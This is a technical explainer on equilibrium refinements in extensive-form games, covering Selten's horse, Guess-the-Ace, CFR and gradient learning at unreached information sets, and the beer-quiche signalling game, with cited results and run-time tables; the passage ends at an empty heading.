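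The probability of L therefore falls slowly, reaching 10⁻⁵ only when λ is about 69,000. But ordinary floating-point numbers can't represent the probabilities of D and d once λ passes about 745, so the belief, which is a ratio of these probabilities, would become 0/0. Turocy's method avoids this by working with their logarithms, but the logarithms go to −∞ along the path.

*A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* proposes a different path to keep the variables bounded. A variable t falls from 1 to 0. At each information set, the player maximises a weighted sum of the payoff, with weight 1 − t, and a penalty for moving away from a starting strategy, with weight t. The payoffs are calculated against opponents who make small mistakes that shrink with t. The method writes each probability as exp(1 − 1/w), so w goes to 0 when the probability does.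 The paper tests the method on two games, each with a unique sequential equilibrium:

| Method | Game with exact value 2/7 ≈ 0.285714 | Game with exact value 2/3 ≈ 0.666667 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambit 16.2.1 | 0.284830 | 0.666252 |
| Turocy's equations, separate program | 0.284789 | 0.665893 |
| New method, stopped at t < 10⁻⁵ | 0.285710 | 0.666654 |

The new method is much closer, but part of the difference may come from how far each program followed its path, since Gambit's logit method is more accurate with a tighter tolerance.

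The paper also reports run times on a server with two Intel Xeon processors. Each row below gives the average time for the faster of two versions over ten games with random payoffs. The slower version took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long.

| Players | Information sets | Moves at each set | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 for player 1, 10 for the others | 36 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2 for player 1, 25 for the others | 189 seconds |
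| 2 | 32 | 2 | 65 seconds |
| 2 | 128 | 2 | 681 seconds |
| 7 | 16 | 2 to 5 | 2,226 seconds |

The seven-player games took between 10 minutes and more than two hours, even though they have only 16 information sets. Games with 128 information sets are far beyond the symbolic method. The user gives up completeness, though, because each run returns one equilibrium and doesn't show whether others exist.

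You can also apply the paper's definition of sequential equilibrium by hand. It relaxes the ε-perfect strategies behind trembling-hand perfection, so that a move has to be rare only if it is worse than another by more than γ. Letting ε and then γ go to zero gives exactly the sequential equilibria. For the horse, this gives the same L-shaped set as the algebra, and trembling-hand perfection allows the same strategies.

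### Where learners can get stuck

Suppose that three learners are playing D, c and L. Players 1 and 2 get 3 every time and player 3 gets 2, though player 2 never moves. None of them has any evidence against their strategy. The players' gains from deviating also sum to zero, so the strategies would pass a test for Nash equilibrium. To detect the error, you have to evaluate player 2's choice at a position that play never reaches, where c earns 3 points less than d.

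Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium in 1993 to describe resting points of this kind. Each player's strategy is a best response to what that player believes about the others. These beliefs must be correct wherever play goes but can be wrong at information sets that play never reaches.

D and L are self-confirming with any plan for player 2. This includes D, d and L, which is not a Nash equilibrium because player 1 could get 4 by playing C. The profile is self-confirming because player 1 can believe that player 2 would play c, and never sees evidence against that belief while playing D. Likewise, C and c are self-confirming with any plan for player 3, even always playing L, provided that players 1 and 2 expect R. Self-confirming equilibrium therefore allows the same two outcomes as Nash equilibrium, but more strategy profiles that lead to them.

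CFR can end up at either outcome, depending on where it starts. The following results come from working through its update rule by hand, with all three players updating simultaneously. From uniform play, player 2 switches to d and player 3 to L in the second iteration, and player 1 plays only C from the third. Player 3 then faces only d and moves to R, playing L with probability 0.75, 0.125 and 0 in the fourth, fifth and sixth iterations. Player 2 has built up a large negative regret for c, so it doesn't start playing c until the thirteenth iteration. From the fourteenth iteration on, the players play exactly C, c and R.

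If CFR starts instead with regret totals that make it play D, c and L, its strategy never changes. Because player 1 always plays D, play never reaches player 2's information set. The counterfactual values of c and d are therefore both zero and their regrets don't change, even though the algorithm has access to the whole tree. CFR's convergence theorem doesn't apply because the game has three players.

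### How exploration undoes the bad equilibrium

Now suppose each move must have a probability of at least 0.01, so that every player keeps exploring. Let each player adjust their strategy by gradient steps, as in the earlier poker example. The rates of change are

- g₁ = 3z − (1 − y + 4yz) for the probability x of D;
- (1 − x)(4z − 1) for the probability y of d;
- 2x − (1 − x)y for the probability z of L.

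With a learning rate of 0.01 and a start as close as possible to D, c and L, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Player 1 plays C in one game out of a hundred. Player 2 gains from playing d in those games, but because they are so rare, it takes about 2,200 updates for the probability of d to rise from 0.01 to 2/3.
2. C is now better than D for player 1. Player 1 switches to C, and player 2 moves to d faster because play reaches player 2 more often.
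3. Once player 1 plays D less than about a third of the time, most games that reach player 3 come through d. Player 3 switches to R, which makes d worse than c, and player 2 returns to c. Steps 2 and 3 together take about 400 updates.
4. D and d are both at their minimum of 0.01, so player 3 thinks each is about equally likely and starts returning to L. Play reaches player 3 in only 2 per cent of games, so it takes about 2,400 updates for the probability of L to rise to 1/4.
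5. Player 2 then begins to play d slightly more often. The strategies settle into a small loop around 0.01 for D, 0.02 for d and 0.25 for L.

The centre of this loop is the only Nash equilibrium of the game with the minimum probabilities. For a minimum of ε, player 1 plays D with probability ε, player 2 plays d with probability 2ε/(1 − ε), and player 3 plays L with probability 1/4. As ε goes to zero, this equilibrium approaches the sequential equilibrium in which player 3 plays L a quarter of the time. The logit path leads to the sequential equilibrium in which player 3 never plays L, so the kind of mistake determines which member of the family the players reach.

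The time to escape the bad equilibrium is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of exploration. With a minimum probability of 0.001, step 1 takes about 22,000 updates instead of 2,200. If player 1 never explores, step 1 never ends.

Learners who see only their own payoffs need more luck, because player 2 also has to try d. If each player explores in one game out of a hundred, C and d occur together only once in 10,000 games. Player 1 must then learn that C has improved. Suppose 100 earlier trials of C each gave a payoff of 1. Player 1 needs more than 200 trials with a payoff of 4 before C looks better than D if it averages all past payoffs, but only 11 if it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff.

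### Simulated and human learning

Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), in *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, simulated learning in this game and compared it with how people play. In each period, each simulated player shifted their probability by 0.01 towards the best response to the others' last choices. Starting from even probabilities, the players converged to C, c and R after about 165 periods. A quantal response model also approached the equilibria with C and c as the error rate declined.

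People behaved differently in experiments run between 2010 and 2021 with 378 participants. In each period, participants chose a probability for their move, and the computer played the game 100 times with those probabilities. Some participants met new partners each period, while others stayed in the same group of three.

| Treatment | Share of games ending with D and L | Share ending with C and c |
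|---|---|---|
| New partners, 50 periods | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| New partners, 111 to 230 periods | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Same partners, 111 to 230 periods | 0.73 | 0.10 |

The simulated rule matched the early behaviour of most groups with new partners, but play in the longer experiments did not converge to C and c. Over long periods, a reinforcement-learning model from the late 1990s seemed to fit better than the impulse rule.

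Player 2's most common choice was to play d with certainty, and in about a quarter of plays the three strategies were D, d and L. This is the self-confirming profile that isn't a Nash equilibrium. False beliefs are probably only part of the explanation, because many participants in the role of player 1 mixed D and C and so could see how player 2 responded. If player 2 always plays d and player 1 plays D half the time, player 1 averages 3.5 and player 3 still does better with L than with R. Player 1 could get 4 by always playing C, but player 3 would then have a reason to switch to R. Player 1 can keep player 3 at L by giving up some of the immediate gain, which is easier to sustain when the same people play together repeatedly. The experiment is therefore evidence about both repeated play and unvisited positions, and the two effects are hard to separate.

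## A card-guessing game: playing well after an opponent's mistake

Selten's horse has three players and general-sum payoffs, but two-player zero-sum games also have Nash equilibria with bad moves at unreached positions. Strategies in these games are usually judged by their exploitability, which can be zero even when a strategy plays very badly at those positions.

Miltersen and Sørensen (2006), in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, illustrate this with a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles an ordinary deck of 52 cards. Player 1, who can't see the cards, either stops the game, in which case no money changes hands, or asks player 2 whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 pays $1,000 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Player 2's average winnings are:

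| | Player 2 plans to say yes | Player 2 plans to say no |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 asks | 1,000/52 ≈ $19.23 | 51,000/52 ≈ $980.77 |

Player 1 loses money by asking, whatever player 2 plans to say, so player 1 stops in every Nash equilibrium and the game is worth 0. Any plan for player 2, even always saying yes, is therefore part of a Nash equilibrium and has zero exploitability. But if player 1 asks by mistake, always saying yes wins player 2 an average of $19.23. This is $961.54 less than the best answer would win, so player 2 gives up 98 per cent of the available gain.

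Sequential equilibrium rules out the bad answer, but subgame perfection doesn't, because player 2 has one information set with two positions. If player 1 slips and asks with probability ε, the probability of a question with the ace on top is ε/52, so by Bayes' rule player 2 believes with probability 1/52 that the ace is on top, whatever ε is. Player 2 must therefore say no. The belief has only one possible value because chance alone separates the two positions, whereas in the horse it depended on which of two players was more likely to slip. A concept that applied Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches would let player 2 believe that the ace was on top, and so allow the bad answer.

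Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer pointed out this kind of behaviour in the 1990s in strategies computed with sequence-form linear programs. Alex Selby found it in a solution of simplified Texas hold'em. Miltersen and Sørensen describe it as returning gifts, because a player whose strategy only has to secure the value of the game can give back whatever they gained from an opponent's mistake.

### Why a linear program can return the bad answer

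Let y(yes) and y(no) be the probabilities of player 2's answers, and let u be an upper limit on player 1's average payoff. Player 2's linear program is to minimise u subject to

u ≥ 0, u ≥ −19.23 · y(yes) − 980.77 · y(no), y(yes) + y(no) = 1, and both y ≥ 0.

The first limit comes from stopping and the second from asking. The lowest possible u is 0, and the second limit has no effect because it is always negative. Every pair of probabilities is therefore optimal. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from one corner of the set of permitted solutions to another until it finds an optimal one. Here the corners are "always yes" and "always no", and the order in which the solver examines the variables determines which one it returns. Gambit's solver returned "always yes" when Miltersen and Sørensen tried it.

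The gap between u and the second limit is the amount player 1 would lose to player 2 by asking. This gap does not count toward the objective.

Miltersen and Sørensen give it a value by forcing every move to have a small positive probability. Each sequence of one move must have a weight of at least ε, each sequence of two moves at least ε², and so on. Write s(stop) and s(ask) for the gaps in the two limits. Player 2's program is now to minimise

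u − ε · s(stop) − ε · s(ask)

subject to u ≥ s(stop), u ≥ −19.23 · y(yes) − 980.77 · y(no) + s(ask), y(yes) + y(no) = 1, both y ≥ ε, and both s ≥ 0. The best u is still 0, which makes s(stop) 0 and s(ask) equal to 19.23 · y(yes) + 980.77 · y(no). The objective is −ε times this sum, so player 2 puts as much weight as possible on no. The probability of no is 1 − ε, which goes to 1 as ε goes to 0. Miltersen and Sørensen prove that the same construction leads to a sequential equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall.

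The powers of ε are necessary because a minimum of ε for every sequence can fail, as Farina and Sandholm (2021) show in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*. In their example, player 1 should choose a, which ends the game with a payoff of 2. After the mistake b, player 2 may move to a position where player 1 chooses between c, worth 1, and d, worth −2. If c and d each need a weight of ε, b needs a weight of 2ε, the sum of the two. Player 1 gives b no more than that, so c and d get equal shares, and player 1 chooses d half the time however small ε is. With a minimum of ε² for the longer sequences, the share of d is about ε, which goes to zero as ε does.

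### Calculating with an infinitely small number

The next problem is choosing a small enough ε. Each game has a threshold below which the same corner stays optimal, but writing down an ε that is sure to be below it can take more digits than the whole description of the game. Miltersen and Sørensen avoid this by running the simplex method with ε as a symbol. Some numbers in the calculation become polynomials in ε, and the program compares two polynomials by their coefficients at the lowest power where they differ. In Guess-the-Ace, the objective is about 0 − 19.23ε for yes and 0 − 980.77ε for no. The constants are equal, so the program compares the coefficients of ε.

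At an off-path information set, the weights of a player's sequences may all go to zero, but their ratios still determine the behaviour there. If a sequence has weight ε and its good continuation has weight ε − ε², the probability of the continuation is (ε − ε²)/ε = 1 − ε. The computer therefore has to divide the weights before it takes the limit as ε goes to zero.

A Java program took 6 seconds to find a sequential equilibrium for a three-card poker game with 91 positions, using exact fractions. Gambit's logit method took 75 seconds using floating-point numbers.

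### Perfect, quasi-perfect and proper equilibrium

In a sequential equilibrium, players exploit past mistakes but not necessarily future ones. The three-card game is Kuhn poker with an added option to raise once. Suppose player 1 checks with the highest card and player 2 bets. Raising is never worse for player 1 than calling, and it wins more if player 2 wrongly calls the raise. Player 1 still calls in the linear program's solution. This is consistent with sequential equilibrium because a sensible player 2 would never call the raise.

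Normal-form perfect equilibrium excludes this call. In two-player games, it allows exactly those Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some other strategy and sometimes does worse. It also excludes saying yes in Guess-the-Ace, but not if player 1 can hand over another $1,000 after the answer. Saying yes is then no longer dominated, because player 1 might give the money only after a yes. Sequential equilibrium excludes saying yes in this version because player 1 would have no reason to give the money away.

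Miltersen and Sørensen's method computes Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984), which excludes both kinds of bad play. At each information set, players choose what is best if their opponents make small mistakes and they themselves make none from then on. In an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium), players also allow for their own future mistakes.

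A one-player game shows how extensive-form perfection and quasi-perfection differ. The player chooses Safe, which gives 0, or Risky, which leads to a second choice between 0 and −1,000. Under extensive-form perfection, the player must allow for a small probability ε of making the wrong second choice. Risky then gives −1,000ε on average, so the player must choose Safe. Under quasi-perfection, the player expects to make the second choice correctly, so both options give 0 and either is allowed. Each concept allows some equilibria that the other rules out, and in some games no equilibrium satisfies both. Farina and Sandholm report a consensus in favour of quasi-perfection, mainly because extensive-form perfection sometimes allows dominated strategies.

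None of these concepts determines which mistakes are more likely. Suppose player 1 either stops or lays a red or black card face down, and player 2 guesses the colour. Player 2 wins $1,000 for correctly guessing red, $10 for correctly guessing black, and nothing for a wrong guess. If player 1 lays a card by mistake, player 2 should guess red if the probability of red is above 1/101 and black if it is below. Consistency allows any ratio between the probabilities of the two mistakes, so every guessing strategy is part of a sequential equilibrium.

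Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) requires that a mistake that costs a player more be at most a small fraction ε as likely as one that costs less. If player 2 guessed red with probability above 1/101, laying a red card would cost player 1 more than laying a black one. Red would then be much rarer, and player 2 should always guess black, which contradicts the assumption. If the probability were below 1/101, black would be much rarer and player 2 should always guess red, which is also a contradiction. The only proper equilibrium therefore has player 2 guess red with probability 1/101. This wins an average of $9.90 whichever card player 1 lays, the most player 2 can guarantee after a mistake.

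### An exact algorithm for larger games

Solving the perturbed program with ε as a symbol is slow, and so is solving it with an extremely small number. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018), in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, found a way to use moderate values of ε and still get an exact answer. Each corner of a linear program has a basis, the set of variables that may be non-zero there. A basis is stable if it remains optimal for every sufficiently small ε. The algorithm works as follows:

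1. Find an ordinary Nash equilibrium, as a starting point.
2. Set ε to 1/10 and solve the perturbed program.
3. Test whether the basis is stable. It is optimal as long as certain functions of ε are non-negative, so the program expands each one as a power series around ε = 0 and checks the sign of its first non-zero coefficient.
4. If the basis is stable, calculate the limit of its solution as ε goes to 0. If not, halve ε, solve again and repeat the test.

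In Guess-the-Ace, every ε below one half gives the same corner, so the first trial succeeds. In general, the number of trials is at most polynomial in the size of the game. The table gives average run times from Farina and colleagues. In Goofspiel, players bid cards for prizes.

| Game | Leaves | Nash | Quasi-perfect, symbolic ε | Quasi-perfect, tiny ε | Quasi-perfect, new method | Extensive-form perfect, new method |
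|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 30 | 1 ms | 78 ms | 28 ms | 80 ms | 6 ms |
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 1,116 | 59 ms | 36 min | 37 s | 2.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Leduc, 5 ranks | 5,500 | 372 ms | over 6 h | 28 min | 7 s | 61 s |
| Leduc, 9 ranks | 32,724 | 4.9 s | over 6 h | over 6 h | 52 s | 23 min |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 13,824 | 61 s | over 6 h | over 6 h | 3.4 min | 2.5 min |

For five-rank Leduc, the tiny ε that guarantees a correct quasi-perfect equilibrium is about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³. The new method stopped at 1/2,560.

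Farina and Sandholm reduced the computation further by letting only one player make mistakes, as when a computer plays a human. Then ε appears only in the objective, so a solution for one value of ε is a valid starting point for the next. The one-sided solver was usually four to five times as fast as the two-sided one. It also solved a poker endgame with 21.6 million leaves from a match played by Libratus, a program that beat top professionals. The solver for extensive-form perfect equilibrium failed on this endgame for both players, and the solver for two-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium failed for one.

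They also tested whether refined strategies win more against imperfect opponents, using the intermediate strategies from a CFR run as the opponents. The refined strategies usually won more than the Nash strategies from two commercial solvers, though in Liar's Dice the commercial solvers' strategies did better against some opponents. An ordinary solver can return a sensible strategy by luck. In an earlier experiment on two small poker games, which Farina and colleagues mention, avoiding dominated strategies worked as well as quasi-perfection. None of these studies tested the strategies against people.

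### How hard the problem is in general

The difficulty depends mainly on the number of players and whether the game is zero-sum. The classes in the table apply to Nash equilibrium and to all the refinements above except extensive-form proper equilibrium, a variant discussed below.

| Game | Complexity of finding one equilibrium | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | Polynomial time | The time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game tree. |
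| Two players, general-sum | PPAD-complete | A solution must exist because it lies at the end of a path whose start is known, but the path may be exponentially long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows such a path. A fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would solve every problem in the class quickly, and nobody has found one. |
| Three or more players | FIXP_a-complete to approximate | The task is to calculate, to a given number of digits, a point that a function maps to itself. The function uses only basic arithmetic, maximum and minimum. Exact solutions may be irrational. |

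With three or more players, the approximation has to be close to an actual equilibrium. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014), which covers games in table form, notes that ε-perfect strategies are a step in defining a perfect equilibrium and not a natural numerical approximation to one.

Proper equilibrium was the last of these concepts to be placed in the table. The obvious method ranks every whole strategy by how much it loses, but a player with d yes-or-no decisions has 2ᵈ strategies. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ranking can be done without listing every strategy. In the simplest case, where the d decisions are independent, it is enough to rank the d individual mistakes and give the mistake that loses least a probability of ε, the next ε², and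 so on. Some distribution over whole strategies has these mistake probabilities and also gives all 2ᵈ strategies probabilities in the correct order. The paper extends this result to game trees, where finding a normal-form proper equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. If the permitted strategies can instead form any set described by linear constraints, finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard, so a fast method is very unlikely.

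*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, November 2026) settled the two-player zero-sum case for a variant of proper equilibrium. The variant ranks the moves at each information set while keeping all other choices fixed, including the player's own later mistakes. In the game with Safe and Risky, it requires Safe, while normal-form proper equilibrium also allows Risky. Ganzfried's program makes successively worse moves less likely by a factor of ε, then uses a stable basis to calculate the limit as ε goes to 0 in exact fractions.

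### What learners do when nobody asks

CFR solves Guess-the-Ace correctly if it starts from uniform play and updates both players at the same time. In the first iteration, asking costs player 1 an average of $500, so the regrets are +250 for stopping and −250 for asking. Player 1 asks half the time, so player 2's counterfactual values are 9.62 for yes and 490.38 for no, and the regrets are −240.38 and +240.38. From the second iteration on, player 1 always stops and player 2 always says no. Player 2's regrets stop changing because play no longer reaches that player's information set, as happened in Selten's horse.

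The result is different if the updates alternate and player 1 goes first. Before player 2 has calculated any regrets, player 1 has already switched to always stopping. Player 2's counterfactual values are then zero from the start, so regret matching keeps its strategy uniform. Player 2 says yes half the time forever, which costs it $481 whenever player 1 makes a mistake. Both versions satisfy CFR's convergence theorem, and player 2's exploitability is zero in both.

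Learners that sample games have a related problem, because player 2 learns only from the games in which player 1 asks. Suppose player 1 asks in game n with probability 1/n, as an experiment. Player 2 then gets about 14 questions in the first million games, which is enough here. But a position reached only after two such experiments comes up in game n with probability 1/n², so the expected number of visits stays below two however long training lasts.

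Even without sampling noise, policy-gradient learning slows down. Suppose each player has a score for each move, plays moves with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and adjusts the scores by tiny gradient steps, with the same learning rate for both players. As player 1 asks less often, player 2's gradient shrinks in proportion. If both start from even probabilities, then by the time player 1 asks in one game in a hundred, player 2 still says yes 17 per cent of the time. When player 1 asks in one game in a million, player 2 still says yes 7 per cent of the time.

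Exploitability misses all of these differences, so researchers working on refinements report a second number. Information-set regret is how much a player could gain at an information set if play had already arrived there, with Bayes' rule dividing the probability between its positions. For Guess-the-Ace, the calculations above give:

| How player 2's strategy was found | Probability of yes | Player 2's exploitability | Regret if asked |
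|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit's linear program | 1 | 0 | $962 |
| CFR, player 1 updates first | 0.5 | 0 | $481 |
| Policy gradient, player 1 asks in 1 game in 100 | 0.17 | 0 | $164 |
| Policy gradient, player 1 asks in 1 game in a million | 0.07 | 0 | $69 |
| CFR, simultaneous updates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Computing this regret requires beliefs at off-path information sets, which chance determines in this game. In other games, the beliefs depend on which small mistakes players are assumed to make, so two papers can report different regret for the same strategies.

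### Learning with forced mistakes

If every move has a minimum probability, play always has some chance of reaching every decision point. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) adds this minimum to CFR+. With two moves and a minimum of 0.01, regret matching mixes two strategies, which play the moves with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 or the reverse, instead of mixing the pure moves. In the alternating version of Guess-the-Ace, player 1 now asks 1 per cent of the time, so player 2 has a positive regret for "no" at the first update and raises its probability to 0.99. In the paper's tests, the method converged about as fast as standard algorithms, and its strategies were orders of magnitude closer to an equilibrium refinement.

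With a fixed minimum, however, exploitability can't go to zero, because Player 1 loses an average of about $10 a game by asking 1 per cent of the time. A smaller minimum reduces the loss but, as in the horse game, slows the correction of errors in proportion. In a deep tree, a position that takes d mistakes to reach can have a probability as low as εᵈ.

In *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) lower the minimum action probability during training. Their version of CFR starts with a minimum of 0.1 in most games and lowers it whenever the largest information-set regret falls below a threshold, which it then lowers too. With a fixed minimum of 0.1, regret fell quickly but exploitability stayed high. With 0.001, regret fell slowly, and in three-rank Goofspiel it did not improve. The adaptive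 version did well on both measures across Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice. The convergence proof covers a fixed minimum and assumes that each stage of training runs indefinitely, so the finite stages in the experiments rely on tuning.

Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria*, earlier gave the first iterative algorithm that provably reaches an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium. It combines a minimum probability ε with an entropy bonus of strength 1/λ, which makes the equilibrium unique, and reduces both during training. The bonus must shrink to zero faster than the minimum.

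Guess-the-Ace shows why. If the minimum disappears first, player 1's probability of asking shrinks exponentially as the bonus for randomising is reduced, and so does player 2's gain from planning the right answer. That gain soon becomes much smaller than the bonus, and player 2 ends up saying yes half the time. If the bonus is instead ε², player 2's gain is proportional to ε and outweighs the bonus. The agent quantal response equilibrium avoids this problem differently, by comparing player 2's payoffs given that player 1 has asked. With the prize counted as 1 and a temperature of 0.2, player 2 says yes less than 1 per cent of the time.

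Bernasconi and colleagues measured the average regret over all information sets, while Ren and colleagues measured the largest. The average was orders of magnitude lower for Bernasconi and colleagues' algorithm than for CFR. The sum of the two players' exploitabilities was lower for their algorithm than for CFR on Kuhn poker, about the same on Leduc and higher on Goofspiel. CFR could therefore be the better choice against a perfect opponent but the worse one against an opponent who makes mistakes.

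### When a perfect opponent does arrive

Off-path errors can also help a perfect opponent if the computer solves only part of a game at a time. Poker programs often calculate a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and refine the part they have reached during play. To keep the refined strategy safe, they solve a modified version of that part, called a gadget game. In one common type, the opponent can either play on or take the payoff that a best response to the blueprint would have earned. In equilibrium the opponent may always take the payoff, just as player 1 always stops in Guess-the-Ace, so the gadget game barely restricts how the program replies if the opponent plays on. In the full game, the opponent doesn't have the option to take that payoff.

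Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, give a small example. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 1 either names a side or forfeits. Player 1 gets 1 for the right side, 0 for the wrong one and −1 for forfeiting, so the game is worth 1/2 to player 1. A blueprint that forfeits half the time and otherwise names heads earns 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails, which makes its exploitability 1. This blueprint is still an equilibrium strategy in the gadget game, because player 2 gains nothing by playing on. If player 2 must play on with a small probability, player 1 stops forfeiting, and the exploitability in the full game is at most 1/2.

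Only the opponent's added choices need forced mistakes, so the calculation takes little more computation than an ordinary one. In standard benchmark games, Kubíček and colleagues found that solving gadget games this way could reduce the exploitability of the whole strategy by more than 50 per cent.

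## A signalling game: two sequential equilibria and which one learners reach

In a signalling game, a sender who privately knows their own type chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees the signal but not the type chooses a response. Guess-the-Ace has one sensible answer, which can be found with the stricter equilibrium concepts, but a signalling game can have two sequential equilibria with quite different outcomes. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, point out that such games typically have many sequential equilibria, because the receiver may believe almost anything after a signal that nobody was expected to send. In their best-known example, the signal is the sender's choice of breakfast.

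### Beer or quiche

Chance makes the sender strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The sender chooses beer or quiche, and the receiver then decides whether to fight. A strong sender prefers beer and a weak one prefers quiche, and the preferred breakfast is worth 1. Avoiding a fight is worth 2 to either type. The receiver wants to fight only weak senders, and we give the receiver 1 for fighting a weak sender or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The sender's payoffs are:

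| Sender | Beer, no fight | Beer, fight | Quiche, no fight | Quiche, fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The receiver has two information sets, one for each breakfast, and each contains a position for a strong sender and one for a weak sender. Fighting is better if the probability of a weak sender is above 1/2.

Let b be the probability that the receiver fights after beer, and q the probability of a fight after quiche. Beer then beats quiche by

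- 1 − 2(b − q) for the strong sender;
- −1 − 2(b − q) for the weak sender.

Suppose both types drink beer. The receiver then learns nothing from seeing beer, so they still believe the sender is weak with probability 0.1 and don't fight. The strong sender gets 3, the highest payoff in the game. The weak sender gets 2 and would get 3 − 2q from quiche, where q is the probability that the receiver fights after quiche, so the weak sender stays with beer if q is at least 1/2. The receiver is willing to fight that often if they believe a quiche eater is weak with probability at least 1/2.

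Now suppose both types eat quiche. The receiver again doesn't fight, and the weak sender gets 3. The strong sender gets 2 and would get 3 − 2b from beer, so b must be at least 1/2. The receiver must therefore believe that a beer drinker is weak with probability at least 1/2.

Both outcomes are pooling equilibria, meaning that the two types send the same signal. The game has no other equilibrium outcomes. If the types chose different breakfasts, the receiver would fight whoever chose the weak sender's breakfast, and the weak sender would switch. If the weak sender mixed, b − q would have to be −1/2, so the strong sender would always drink beer. Quiche would then reveal a weak sender, so q would be 1 and b would have to be 1/2. But at least 90 per cent of beer drinkers would be strong, so the receiver wouldn't fight them and b would be 0. If the strong sender mixed, the weak sender would always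 eat quiche. Beer would then reveal a strong sender, so b would be 0, but the strong sender is only willing to mix if b is at least 1/2.

### Both outcomes are sequential

Every belief in these equilibria is consistent. If both types eat quiche, except that the strong sender slips to beer with probability s and the weak sender with probability w, Bayes' rule gives

P(weak | beer) = 0.1w / (0.1w + 0.9s).

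As in Selten's horse, this belief can approach any value from 0 to 1. It is at least 1/2 when w is at least 9s, so the equilibrium requires the weak sender, who dislikes beer, to choose it by mistake at least nine times as often as the strong sender, who likes it. Pooling on beer requires the same ratio of mistaken quiche choices, but there the weak sender is the one who likes quiche.

Sequential equilibrium therefore rules out no Nash equilibrium here, since any off-path response that supports one is optimal for some belief. Myerson's proper equilibrium doesn't rule out pooling on quiche either, although it makes mistakes with larger losses rarer. Suppose the receiver always fights beer drinkers. The strong sender loses 1 by switching to beer and the weak sender loses 3, but proper equilibrium compares whole plans, made before chance draws the type. A plan in which only the strong type drinks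 beer loses 0.9 · 1 = 0.9, while a plan in which only the weak type does loses 0.1 · 3 = 0.3. The second mistake is therefore much more common, so the receiver should believe that a beer drinker is weak.

### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion compares the types directly. Take an equilibrium and a signal that nobody sends in it.

1. Exclude every type that would do worse than in the equilibrium by sending the signal, even if the receiver gave the most favourable response that some belief could justify.
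2. Let the receiver hold any belief over the remaining types. If some remaining type would gain from sending the signal under every optimal response to such a belief, the equilibrium fails.

In the equilibrium with quiche, the weak sender gets 3 and can get at most 2 from beer, so step 1 excludes the weak type. The strong sender gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. The receiver must therefore believe that a beer drinker is strong, and doesn't fight, so the strong sender switches and the equilibrium fails. In the equilibrium with beer, the strong sender already gets 3, so step 1 excludes the strong type. The receiver then believes that a quiche eater is weak and fights, which would give the weak sender 1 instead of 2, so this equilibrium passes.

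Game theorists usually justify the two steps as an implicit speech by the strong sender: "I am drinking beer, and you should believe that I am strong, because a weak sender could only lose by doing this." The main objection, known as the Stiglitz critique after Joseph Stiglitz, is that if the receiver expects strong senders to make this speech, the receiver should conclude that anyone still eating quiche is weak, and fight them. Weak senders would then drink beer too, so drinking beer would no longer show that a sender is strong.

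*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) raises a related problem using Michael Spence's model of education. A share p of workers are worth 1 to a firm, and the rest are worth 2. If nobody gets an education, the firm pays everyone the average, 2 − p. The intuitive criterion rules out this outcome for every p, however small, and selects one in which the better workers get an education to show their worth, even when every worker prefers the first outcome.

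Suppose, for example, that a unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 1/2, and that p is 1 per cent. Without education everyone earns 1.99. With 0.015 units, the less productive worker would get at most 2 − 0.015 = 1.985, which is a loss, but the more productive worker could get 2 − 0.0075 = 1.9925. That possible gain of 0.0025 is enough for the pooling outcome to fail the criterion. In the outcome that passes, the more productive workers buy one full unit and get 1.5, and the others get 1.

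Defenders of the criterion reply that it tests whether an equilibrium can survive once everyone takes it for granted. If one type can profitably break away, the equilibrium isn't a settled way to play, wherever play goes next. This reply is convincing for beer and quiche. Even after the weak senders follow, 90 per cent of beer drinkers are strong, so the receiver still doesn't fight and the strong sender still gets 3 instead of 2. The reply is less convincing for education. If the less productive workers also buy 0.015 units, the firm goes back to paying 1.99, and the more productive workers end up with 1.9825, less than they started with.

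### What a solver returns

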